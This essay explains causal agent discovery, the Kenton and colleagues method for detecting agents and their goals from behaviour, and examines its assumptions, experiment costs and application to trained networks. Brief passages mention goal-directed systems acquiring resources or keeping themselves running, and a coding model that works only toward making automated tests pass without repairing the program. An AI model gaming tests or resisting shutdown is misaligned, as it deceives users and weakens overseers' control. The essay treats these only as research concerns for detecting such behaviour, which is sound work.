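# Detecting agents in trained neural networks from their behaviour

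## What it means to detect an agent from behaviour

Causal agent discovery is an experimental method for identifying which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions aim at. The experimenter changes the consequences of the system's actions and checks whether the system then acts differently, without needing to look inside it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues gave the method its present form in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They drew on causal modelling, the mathematical study of how setting one quantity affects another, and proved that their algorithm gives the right answer for a class of idealised models. It is much less clear what the method can establish about trained neural networks.

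Kenton and colleagues begin by comparing a firm, which is an agent, with a rock, which is not. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. The rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe and reduce the flow of water. The firm would probably change its price if customers became more sensitive to price and it learned of this, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

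A policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm meets this condition, but a rock does not. The condition concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, so a record of its behaviour in one unchanging environment cannot establish whether it is an agent.

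An earlier version of the idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues offered a formal version, which defines an agent as a system whose behaviour can be compressed, or described more briefly, using an objective function. Kenton and colleagues find two faults with this. When a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its policy is already too short to compress. And because compression depends only on what the system actually does, a rock might count as an agent. Their causal definition avoids both problems, but a very simple system could satisfy it. It doesn't require self-awareness, planning or flexibility, which other writers expect of a "goal-directed" system.

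### A mouse on ice

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth 0.

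Three variables describe one run, or episode, of this world: the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). A causal graph is a diagram of such variables, with an arrow from one to another wherever setting the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Here the graph is D → X → U. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and the effects of interventions determine which way the arrows point. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a garden sprinkler in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. Turning the sprinkler on today affects how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow has no effect on today's sprinkler. Data on how often the two occur together would not show which way the influence runs.

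An influence diagram is a graph of this kind whose variables are labelled as decisions, utilities or chance variables. A decision is a variable whose rule an agent chooses, and a utility is a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average. The rules for chance variables are given. In the mouse world, D is a decision, X is a chance variable and U is a utility. Kenton and colleagues call the labelled diagram a game graph because it can also show several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Economists and decision theorists usually start from such a diagram, whereas the aim of causal agent discovery is to find one by experiment.

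The mouse sees nothing before it moves, so its policy is just a direction. It finds the cheese by going right in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. A clockwork toy that can only roll right gets the cheese just as often over many episodes, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in this world.

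Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to find this out. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should change its policy. The toy keeps rolling right and succeeds 30% of the time.

Not every intervention separates them. At q = 0.6 the cheese is on the left four times as often as before, but the mouse still has a 0.55 chance of getting it by going right and only 0.45 by going left. An ideal mouse would therefore behave as before, and the experimenter would learn nothing. A less than ideal learner might go right a little less reliably, because the advantage is now so small. In general, the difference between the two probabilities is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best move changes only when one of p and q crosses one half and the other does not.

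| p (keeps its footing) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

When p or q is exactly one half, both moves are equally good, and a switch between them would mean nothing.

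### Changing a value and changing a rule

The variables D, X and U take values in each episode, whereas p and q belong to the rules that produce those values. For example, p belongs to the rule for the mouse's position. Kenton and colleagues call variables like D, X and U object-level variables and pair each with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule for how it depends on its causes. Their plain-language account, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), labels the mouse's three mechanisms as its policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable and any links among the mechanisms. The mouse's graph has two such links, from iciness to policy and from cheese distribution to policy.

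Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, air temperature depends on altitude by the same physical law in every country, whatever its mountains look like. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy depends on the rules governing what happens after it acts. In the mouse's graph, the object-level arrows run from the choice towards the cheese, and the arrows between mechanisms run the other way.

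The distinction also divides interventions into two sorts, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalises as interventions before and after agents choose their policies. Suppose the mouse plays the same game repeatedly and learns only from past episodes. In a mechanism intervention, the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in every episode from now on, so the mouse can notice and adjust. She measures the effect over many episodes once the mouse's behaviour has settled. In an object-level intervention, she moves the cheese once, without warning, after the mouse has settled into going right, so the mouse goes right and misses it. The miss is not evidence against the mouse being an agent, because the mouse had no opportunity to adapt.

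The two links into the mouse's policy also differ in their source. Suppose the experimenter made the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ended up. The mouse would then have no reason to respond to the iciness of the floor, so it values its position only as a way to get the cheese. The discovery algorithm uses tests like this to decide which variables to label as utilities.

### Trained networks

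Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The system chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the very large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on. The weights usually stay fixed after training. With this frozen policy, the system still reacts to what it observes, but by a rule that no longer changes.

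A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. When connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can take actions as well as write. Its weights are normally fixed while people use it, but the text it receives, called the prompt, can give it new information. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that language models can learn some things from the prompt, in addition to what they learned from humans in pre-training.

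Researchers want to know which of these systems are agents partly because a system that competently pursues a goal can do harm in situations its designers did not foresee. Many different goals also give such a system a reason to acquire resources or keep itself running. MacDermott and colleagues hope that understanding agency better would let people evaluate whether a model is dangerously agentic, and perhaps design useful systems that are not.

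Another, more technical reason is that safety researchers already use influence diagrams to work out what a proposed system would have an incentive to do, and their conclusions are only as good as the diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) discusses a content recommender that earns its utility from the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of from real clicks. The hope was that it would gain nothing by nudging people towards extreme, more predictable opinions, and the diagram showed no incentive to do so. Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram does not specify where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to past user data, as is common, then a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and through them the recommender's policy. By the causal definition, the recommender would then be influencing its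 users in a goal-directed way. The diagram is the same whether or not the user model is fit to such data, so distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment on the mechanisms.

### What would have to be true

Applying the mouse experiment to trained networks raises three questions. Can anyone run the experiment? If the network's behaviour changes, what does that show? And does the resulting structure, with its decisions and utilities, reveal a goal inside the network?

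The experiment was easy in the mouse world because the experimenter could set p and q at will and the mouse could learn. A frozen policy does not learn, and Kenton and colleagues accept that by their definition the agent is in general the training process, not the network it produces. An experimenter can retrain the network under new consequences, test it in situations unlike those it trained on, or, with a language model, describe the new consequences in the prompt. Whether these are the same experiment is open to dispute. The definition also requires someone to have already chosen the variables. In the abstract of the journal version, which Kenton and colleagues (2024) reprinted, they claim to discover agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In a comment under zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the work, Ryan Carey objected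 that a physical system does not come divided into object-level and mechanism variables. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on such a division. He saw the main value of the work as conceptual, and called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant". That is a fair defence of the paper, but the problem of identifying agents in practice remains unsolved.

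It is hard to tell whether a system is an agent from either a change in its behaviour or the lack of one. A system that does nothing new may not be an agent, but an ideal mouse also does nothing new at q = 0.6, and neither does a mouse at q = 0.1 that has not discovered the change. For an ambiguous change, suppose a language model answers "right" when a prompt describes the mouse world, then "left" when a revised prompt puts the cheese mostly on the left. The model may have worked out the consequences of each move, or it may have just repeated the cheese's location from the prompt. The last row of the table suggests a check. If the revised prompt also makes the ice reverse most moves, the correct answer is "right" again, but a model that copies would still answer "left". Adaptation also comes in degrees, so a single yes or no may be the wrong result to expect. MacDermott and colleagues propose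 measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which interventions.

Whether a system has an internal goal is the most important question for safety, and behavioural tests answer it least directly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal definition of intention and uses it to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour alone. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's internal model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. For example, a mouse that goes left because it wrongly believes the cheese is there looks from outside like a mouse that dislikes cheese.

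Looking inside the network does not remove the difficulty, because researchers can often find information there that has little effect on the network's behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments with language models in a controlled grid world, similar to the mouse's three squares. A model could act badly even when the information the task required was still available inside it. Editing the model's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect.

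## The discovery algorithm, its assumptions and its cost

Kenton and colleagues turn the mouse experiment into a general procedure with two algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes a collection of interventional distributions, each of which records how often every outcome occurs when the experimenter sets certain variables to certain values. It produces a mechanised causal graph in which some of the links between mechanisms are labelled "terminal". Algorithm 2 uses those labels to produce a game graph with decisions, utilities and agents.

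### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 pools the object-level variables and the mechanisms and tests each ordered pair (W, V). To test whether W directly influences V, the experimenter sets every variable except V, then changes only W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery, because each test leaves one variable unset. The algorithm gives the right graph even when the graph contains loops. The proof takes one line, since the test nearly restates the definition of an arrow.

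The mouse world has six variables: D, X, U and their three mechanisms. Of the 30 ordered pairs, seven have an arrow. The direction D affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, but it has no effect once the experimenter has fixed the mouse's position, so no arrow runs from D to U. Similarly, changing the cheese distribution has no effect on D if she has fixed the policy. If she leaves the policy free and holds the ice at p = 0.75, changing the cheese distribution from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 switches the policy from right to left. The arrow from the cheese distribution therefore goes to the policy, not to D.

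An experimenter who tried only q = 0.9 and q = 0.6 would miss that arrow, because right is the better move at both. In theory, the algorithm avoids this by trying every value of each variable, and Kenton and colleagues assume that each object-level variable has finitely many values. In practice, the experimenter has to choose a few settings and hope that the best policy differs between them.

Before going further, the algorithm checks that the arrows form a mechanised graph. Every object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism pointing at it, and no object-level variable may point at a mechanism. If either condition fails, the algorithm returns an error.

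### The two cutting tests

An arrow into the policy shows that the mouse adapts to something, but not why. Algorithm 1 uses two tests that cut the graph to separate instrumental responses, such as the mouse's response to the ice, from other responses. To cut a variable off from its causes, the experimenter changes the variable's rule so that its value no longer depends on them, and lets the system adapt to this change too. Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention.

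The algorithm uses two cuts to decide whether an arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the mechanism of a possible choice V is terminal. In the outcome cut, the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else, changes W's mechanism and checks whether V's mechanism still responds. If it does, the algorithm provisionally labels the arrow terminal. In the choice cut, the experimenter stops V from affecting anything and changes W's mechanism again. If V's mechanism still responds, the response cannot be due to V's consequences, so the algorithm removes the label.

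The mouse world is small enough to show all of these tests. If nothing is random, the floor and the cheese each follow one of four fixed rules. The table gives the mouse's best move under each combination of rules.

| Floor | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | Cheese on both sides | No cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse ends up where it chose | right | left | either | either |
| Mouse ends up on the opposite side | left | right | either | either |
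| Mouse always ends up on the right | either | either | either | either |
| Mouse always ends up on the left | either | either | either | either |

The four cells at the top left establish both arrows into the policy, since changing the floor or the cheese there reverses the best move. For the arrow from the iciness, the outcome cut makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, as in the last two columns. Changing the floor there gives the mouse no reason to move differently, so the arrow stays unlabelled. The arrow from the cheese distribution needs no outcome cut, because getting the cheese affects no other variable. The mouse responds to the cheese distribution in the top row, so this arrow is labelled. The choice cut corresponds to the last two rows, where the mouse's choice has no effect. Moving the cheese there gives the mouse no reason to change its choice, so the label stays.

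The choice cut is meant to rule out systems that only look purposeful. Suppose a toy has a sensor that turns it towards whichever side usually has the cheese. Its direction follows the cheese, so it passes the outcome cut. But it would still follow the cheese if the floor carried it to the right whatever it did, so it is not labelled an agent. A language model that only repeats the cheese's location from its prompt should fail the choice cut for the same reason.

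### From labels to agents

Algorithm 2 labels variables using the terminal arrows between their mechanisms. The variable at the head of a terminal arrow becomes a decision, the variable at its tail becomes a utility, and every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through a chain, belong to the same agent. In the mouse world, the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese distribution to the policy, so D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable and there is one agent. This matches the diagram the example started from. A system without terminal arrows has no agents, and the output is an ordinary causal graph.

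Kenton and colleagues work through several more examples, including the content recommender. In each, they start from a description of the system, work out what an ideal agent would do under various interventions, and deduce which graph the algorithms would produce. They did not train or measure a system. The examples are good evidence that the procedure makes sense, but they don't show how well it works on the behaviour of an actual network.

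### What the proof requires

Theorem 1 states that if the real system is a game that satisfies five assumptions, then Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns exactly the real game graph. In the main step of the proof, the experimenter picks a path from any given decision to one of the same agent's utilities and makes each variable on the path copy the one before. The utility is now 1 if the agent chooses one option and 0 if it chooses the other, and nothing else depends on the choice. The agent therefore takes the rewarded option and switches when the experimenter reverses the rule for the utility, so the algorithm detects every true decision. A variable that no agent values cannot produce a terminal arrow, because once the experimenter has cut it off from everything downstream, it makes no difference to anyone's expected utility.

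Assumption 1 requires each agent's decisions and utilities to form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, where a decision connects to a utility if it can affect it. A network that handles two unrelated tasks would violate this assumption because its choices in one task do not affect its reward in the other, and the algorithms would report two agents. The assumption also fails when two agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues consider the other four assumptions more benign than this one. That seems right for idealised games, but they look harder to meet in trained networks.

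Under Assumption 2, every agent maximises its expected utility after any set of mechanism interventions, in every situation where it might have to decide. With several agents, each must also respond optimally to the others, so their policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. For a neural network to meet this assumption, training would have to find the best policy after every intervention, including for observations the network rarely encounters. Reinforcement learning mostly improves behaviour in situations that come up during training. A competent but imperfect network would probably respond to large changes in its incentives and miss small ones, so the resulting graph would lack some arrows. A frozen policy can meet the assumption only if its observations reveal the intervention and the policy already has a good response.

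Assumption 3 requires the agent to choose between equally good policies according to a fixed order of preference. This matters because the mouse has no preferred move in 12 of the 16 cells in the table, and both cutting tests rely on those cells. A mouse that arbitrarily goes left in some of them and right in others can gain a terminal arrow that it should not have or lose the one that makes it an agent. Training does not give a network a fixed order of preference. Where reward does not depend on the action, the network's choice may depend on its initial weights and the order of its experience, and so may vary between training runs. A tiny penalty for going right would settle the ties, but it would also give the mouse a second objective.

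Assumption 4 allows terminal arrows to enter only the mechanisms of decisions, so nothing else in the system, including the network's surroundings, may adapt its rule for the sake of the consequences. If an engineer keeps adjusting the floor until the mouse succeeds often enough, the rule for the mouse's position responds to where the cheese is, and the algorithm will label the position a decision. That label fairly describes the engineer's role, but the position is not the mouse's decision. Training pipelines often contain such adaptive parts, for instance a reward model that developers refit as the system changes.

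Finally, Assumption 5 requires that the experimenter can make each variable follow any deterministic function of its causes, in a way the agent can learn about. In a simulator she can do this by editing code, and she can replace the network's own policy with a lookup table. Outside a simulator it is often impossible. For example, nobody can make people's opinions respond to recommended content according to an arbitrary function. Leventov, a commenter under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, argued that a mechanism that nobody can set and that shows up only through its object-level variable is a product of the modeller's imagination and could be anything.

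The mathematics also requires the system of equations to have exactly one solution under every intervention. This holds for one agent in a fixed environment. It can fail when several policies respond to each other, because their mechanisms form a loop and the game may have two stable outcomes or none. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) compares such loops to a ring of gears, in which every neighbouring pair can fit together even if the whole ring does not.

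Theorem 1 applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions exactly, so it puts no bound on how wrong the graph could be for a nearly optimal network.

### Finding decisions without the full graph

Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, under which the procedure finds a decision but may also report decisions that do not exist. The variables must include either the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path from the decision to the utility. The included variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must have interventions that change the agent's best policy for controlling that variable, and must carry them out in a way that lets the policy respond.

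These conditions are much closer to what is possible with a trained network. They do not require perfect play or the ability to impose arbitrary rules, and for the mouse a single well-chosen move of the cheese could be enough. However, the list does not mention ties, and the choice cut still compares policies in circumstances where the choice has no effect. If the system behaves erratically in those circumstances, a decision could lose its label, so the conditions seem to rely implicitly on part of Assumption 3.

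An experimenter who can defend only the weaker conditions can claim to have found an adaptive decision if she has ruled out false alarms, but she cannot infer the whole game graph from the result. In particular, a variable labelled as a utility may be only an intermediate step toward what the system values.

### Counting the experiments

Kenton and colleagues do not count the experiments their procedure needs, but the number can be calculated from its definition. The experimenter leaves each variable free in turn and sets the others to every possible combination of values. In the least demanding case, where each of N variables has two settings, this requires N × 2^(N − 1) interventional distributions. The mouse example has six variables, so it needs 6 × 2^5 = 192. A system with ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms needs 20 × 2^19, or about 10.5 million.

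In the comments under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of N, the number of variables, though he said he had not considered it in detail. That roughly matches the number of ordered pairs, which is 380 for 20 variables, but it omits the settings of all the other variables that the algorithm may have to try for each pair. The algorithm can find an existing arrow early because it stops at the first difference, but it must go through every combination of settings to show that an arrow does not exist.

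Most of the 10.5 million experiments are quick to run in a simulator, since setting an action or a position for one episode takes almost no compute. The exceptions are those that leave the policy free to change, because each may require training the system again. If values in a single episode cannot affect the policy, the experimenter can ignore the ten object-level variables when she tests it and vary only the nine other mechanisms, which gives 2^9 = 512 training conditions for one decision's policy. Leventov also objected to this kind of separation, arguing that humans and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event. The assumption is safer for a frozen network, since no single event can change its weights.

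Doing 512 training runs is feasible for a small grid world but not for a large language model trained from scratch. The number of runs needed is higher than 512, because two settings per mechanism are too few for the cutting tests. A two-valued variable with one two-valued cause already has four possible deterministic rules, as in the table, and one with three such causes has 256.

Chance differences also increase the number of training runs needed. The algorithm compares exact distributions, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many games. The 512 conditions contain 256 pairs that differ only in one given mechanism, and the algorithm draws an arrow if it finds a difference in any of them. If the mechanism has no influence and each comparison gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the probability that none of the 256 gives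 a false alarm is 0.95^256, or about two in a million. The experimenter therefore needs a far stricter threshold for what counts as a difference, and so more training runs in every condition.

When the procedure needs too many conditions, Kenton suggested merging variables into coarser ones. Reducing ten mechanisms to five would cut the number of conditions from 512 to 16. He expected that merging could change how many agents the procedure finds and which variables count as decisions, but not whether it finds any agent. He had no results on this. In the same discussion, Tom Everitt wrote that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet."

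### Faster methods and their price

Kenton and colleagues note in a footnote that more efficient methods could replace leave-one-out discovery, usually in exchange for further assumptions. For the object-level variables, whose graph has no loops, they cite *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012), which proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables. Ten variables therefore need at most four experiments, or nine if the experimenter may randomise only one variable at a time.

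The algorithm needs fewer experiments because it randomises about half of the variables at once. Randomising one variable in a pair and leaving the other alone tests whether the first influences the second. Leaving both alone shows whether they are connected but not in which direction, and randomising both gives no information about the pair. Splitting the variables differently each time puts every pair through a directional test within about log₂(N) rounds, and one round of passive observation provides the remaining information.

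Randomising a set of variables counts here as one "experiment", however many combinations of values it produces. Five two-valued variables, for example, produce 32 combinations. The number hardly matters for actions and positions in a simulator, because every episode can draw a new combination, but each combination of mechanisms requires another training run. Randomising would let the experimenter train on a sample of the 512 conditions instead of all of them, but it requires an assumption that the mouse violates.

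Faithfulness is the assumption that any statistical independence between variables follows from the structure of the graph. Suppose the experimenter trains many mice, setting p to 0.75 or 0.25 and q to 0.9 or 0.1 at random for each one, with equal chances. Of the ideal mice with the cheese mostly on the right, half choose right, because the other half have a floor that usually reverses their moves. Half of the mice with the cheese mostly on the left also choose right. The cheese distribution alone therefore doesn't predict the policy, and neither does the iciness. A method that relies on faithfulness would conclude that neither has an arrow to the policy. Leave-one-out discovery finds both arrows, because it varies each factor while holding the other fixed. Uneven mixes would also reveal them. For example, if 70% of the mice had the firmer floor, 70% would choose right when the cheese was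 mostly on the right and 30% when it was mostly on the left. But the experimenter would have to know in advance that one change can reverse the effect of another.

Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. A network with memory can violate this assumption, since the same hidden memory may affect two successive actions. According to *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020), an algorithm that cannot rule out such hidden causes needs a number of interventions proportional to the number of variables, even if no hidden causes exist.

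Loops among the mechanisms are a further obstacle when several policies respond to each other. The footnote suggests Forré and Mooij's method for these loops. It searches for the graph that best fits the independences in the data and allows for loops, hidden causes and non-linear relations. However, it needs its own form of faithfulness, and Forré and Mooij tested it only on synthetic data.

Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, worked out how many experiments are needed when a causal graph has loops. The number depends on the largest cluster of variables that all influence each other, directly or indirectly. In the worst case, there must be at least as many experiments as the cluster has members, and at least one experiment must set all the members but one. Ten policies that all respond to each other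 would then need at least ten experiments, including one that fixes nine policies and leaves the tenth free, as leave-one-out discovery does. Their method would need at most 18, provided that there are no hidden causes and the equations always have a unique solution. According to *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), only a handful of papers have studied how to design experiments for graphs with loops.

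Testing a diagram that somebody has already proposed takes fewer training conditions. Kenton and colleagues provide a third algorithm that works backwards from a game graph to the mechanism arrows that should exist if the graph is correct. For the mouse, it predicts two arrows into the policy, one from the iciness and one from the cheese distribution, and only the cheese arrow is terminal. Three of the conditions in the table would confirm both arrows, and four more would test the outcome cut once on the iciness arrow and the choice cut once on the cheese arrow. These seven conditions could show that a diagram of the mouse world is wrong, but not that it is complete, because the experimenter would be testing only the arrows she had thought of.

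## Choosing the system and the variables

Before running any of these tests, the experimenter has to choose the system to test. Algorithm 1 takes a list of variables as given, and that list sets the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to show that this boundary can determine whether the system counts as an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. It doesn't adapt to the changed effect of its action, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The thermostat together with its design process therefore does adapt, and that larger system is an agent.

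They treat reinforcement learning the same way, so they count the training process, but generally not the frozen policy, as an agent. They admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Humans are an easier case, since a person will usually adapt once told what has changed.

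### Where the system ends

For a neural network, at least three things could be chosen as the system: the training process, the frozen network, and the network together with any memory or context it builds up while running.

An experimenter can test whether a training process selects behaviour for its consequences by changing the consequences, training again and comparing the resulting policies. Each condition produces a separate network, and no single network adapts to the change. A developer can therefore use a positive result to predict what her training setup would produce in a different world, but not what the network she has already released will do if the world changes.

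A test of the frozen network measures what this set of weights does in new conditions. The policy is fixed, so any change in behaviour comes from the conditions, but it is easily mistaken for a change in policy. Suppose a mouse network sees the cheese before it moves and always heads towards it. If the share of episodes with the cheese on the right falls from 90% to 10%, so does the share in which the network goes right. If the experimenter's variables include what the network sees, she can describe its policy in both conditions as "go to the side with the cheese". If she leaves that variable out, she can only record how often the network goes right, and the policy appears to have changed. The choice cut should detect this mistake, as it does for the toy with a sensor.

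Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the same policy can count as adaptive if any change in output is treated as adaptation, but as fixed if the test is whether the same input always produces the same output.

The third candidate can learn without any change to its weights, because some networks carry an internal memory from one step to the next, and a language model can use the earlier part of a conversation. Suppose a mouse network with memory plays 50 rounds in a row on a floor that reverses most of its moves. If it goes right at first, keeps missing the cheese and then settles on going left, it has adapted within the run. This test shows whether the system can discover that its actions now have different effects, which is probably what people worried about a deployed system most want to know. The answer may depend on how long the run lasts. MacDermott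 and colleagues compare a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time, and suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by intervening at different timescales.

We must also choose which components belong to the agent and which to its environment. Abel and colleagues describe Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers belong to its environment. Similarly, if a language model writes notes to a file and reads them later, the file can be part of the system's memory or part of the world it observes.

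Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, a set of choices about the boundary, the causal variables, and what counts as a goal or as adaptation. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames to later work. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong when the experimenter has a definite question. A developer has good reason to test the network with its memory and tools when deciding whether to release a model, and to test the training process when deciding whether to change the training method. Abel and colleagues also suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive power. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies a similar standard to groups, counting several agents as one when that helps to predict the group's behaviour.

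### What makes a usable variable

Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing variables, but no procedure. A variable should represent something the modeller cares about, either because an agent could use it to influence the world or because it is valuable in itself. It must be clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. The variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Mechanisms are variables too, so the requirements about values and independence presumably apply to them.

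For example, suppose a network moves around a 5 × 5 grid for up to 20 steps, and training rewards it for reaching a coin. The actions are its moves. The outcomes include the squares it visits, whether it collects the coin, how long it takes and the reward. If the coin was usually in the top right corner during training, the candidate utilities include collecting the coin, reaching the corner and receiving the reward.

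Some natural choices of variables don't work. The coin's square, the network's final square and the distance between them can't all be included, because the two squares determine the distance, so the experimenter couldn't set it separately. Another example is a variable for how the episode ended whose only values are "reached the coin" and "reached the corner". Neither value applies if the episode runs out of time, and both apply if the network reaches a coin that is in the corner.

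The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a mechanism. She can measure the policy by recording which moves the network makes in each situation over many episodes, and she can set it by replacing the network with a lookup table. But the same network chooses all 20 moves, so if "mechanism" means the network's weights, the moves share one mechanism and she can't give two of them different rules. If it means the rule in force at a particular step, she can swap in a lookup table at step 7 alone, but she then needs 20 separate policy variables.

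The choice of system also limits which utilities an experimenter can test. The code that computes the reward affects the network during training, but a frozen network usually receives no reward, so changing that code afterwards can't affect its behaviour. Reward is therefore a candidate utility for the training process but not for the finished network.

Suppose a language model has access to a command line and is asked to repair a program so that its automated tests pass. Its actions are the commands it issues and the messages it writes. The outcomes include the state of the program, the state of the tests, whether the tests pass, whether the program really works and whether the user is satisfied. The last three are candidate utilities, and they usually occur together. An experimenter could separate the first two of these by making the tests pass whatever the program does. A model that works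 only towards passing tests would then have no reason to repair the program. The model must have some way to learn of the change, and describing it in the prompt is one way to intervene. The user's satisfaction is harder to use because nobody can set the rule that determines whether a real person is satisfied, although an experimenter could replace the person with a scripted user.

Many tool-using systems also have a filter that can block a command. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, from work by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, in which a human can override an agent's actions. They use one variable for the action the agent chose and another for the action that took effect. An experimenter who records only the commands that ran would be measuring the model's policy and the filter together. If the filter blocked every deletion, for example, the model would appear never to try to delete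 anything.

### Tokens, messages and episodes

The experimenter must also decide how much behaviour counts as one action. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Tokens are the easiest unit to measure and set, because someone with access to the model can read the exact probability of each possible token and force any one of them. But a run of 20 messages with 500 tokens each would contain 10,000 decisions. Most single tokens have no effect on whether the tests pass, so the options would be tied, and the cutting tests are least reliable when there are ties. Tokens make more sense as actions when one token is the whole answer, such as "left" or "right" in the mouse world.

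If each message counts as one decision, the same run has 20 decisions. Messages suit tool use well because the environment usually responds only after a complete command. But there are too many possible messages to list, so the experimenter has to sort them into types, such as editing the program, editing the tests, running the tests and everything else. A message that edits both the program and the tests would fit two types, so that combination needs its own type.

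Treating the whole episode as one action leaves a single decision, perhaps between working on the program, altering the tests and giving up. This keeps the number of variables small, but each observation requires a complete run, and the record hides any change of approach during the run. If the model edits the tests only after three failed repairs, the message-level record shows the switch, but the episode-level record shows only that it altered the tests. The categories must also describe what the model did and not how it turned out, which rules out "repaired the program" because it includes success.

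For a tool-using model, messages seem the best default choice of variables. An episode-level test takes less work and can show whether there is any response worth examining in detail.

### Leaving variables out

The algorithms' labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the true utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. Likewise, if she leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, they label those effects as decisions. Both happen in the mouse world, where D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is its position and U is whether it gets the cheese.

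| Variables included | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| D, X and U | direction | getting the cheese |
| D and U | direction | getting the cheese |
| D and X | direction | position |
| X and U | position | getting the cheese |

In the third row, the cheese is still there, mostly on the right, but the modeller has no variable for it. When she makes the ice reverse most moves, the mouse switches from choosing right to choosing left to keep ending up on the right. The outcome cut can't help her, because nothing in her model depends on the mouse's position. She concludes that the mouse wants to be on the right, so she will mispredict its behaviour if the cheese moves.

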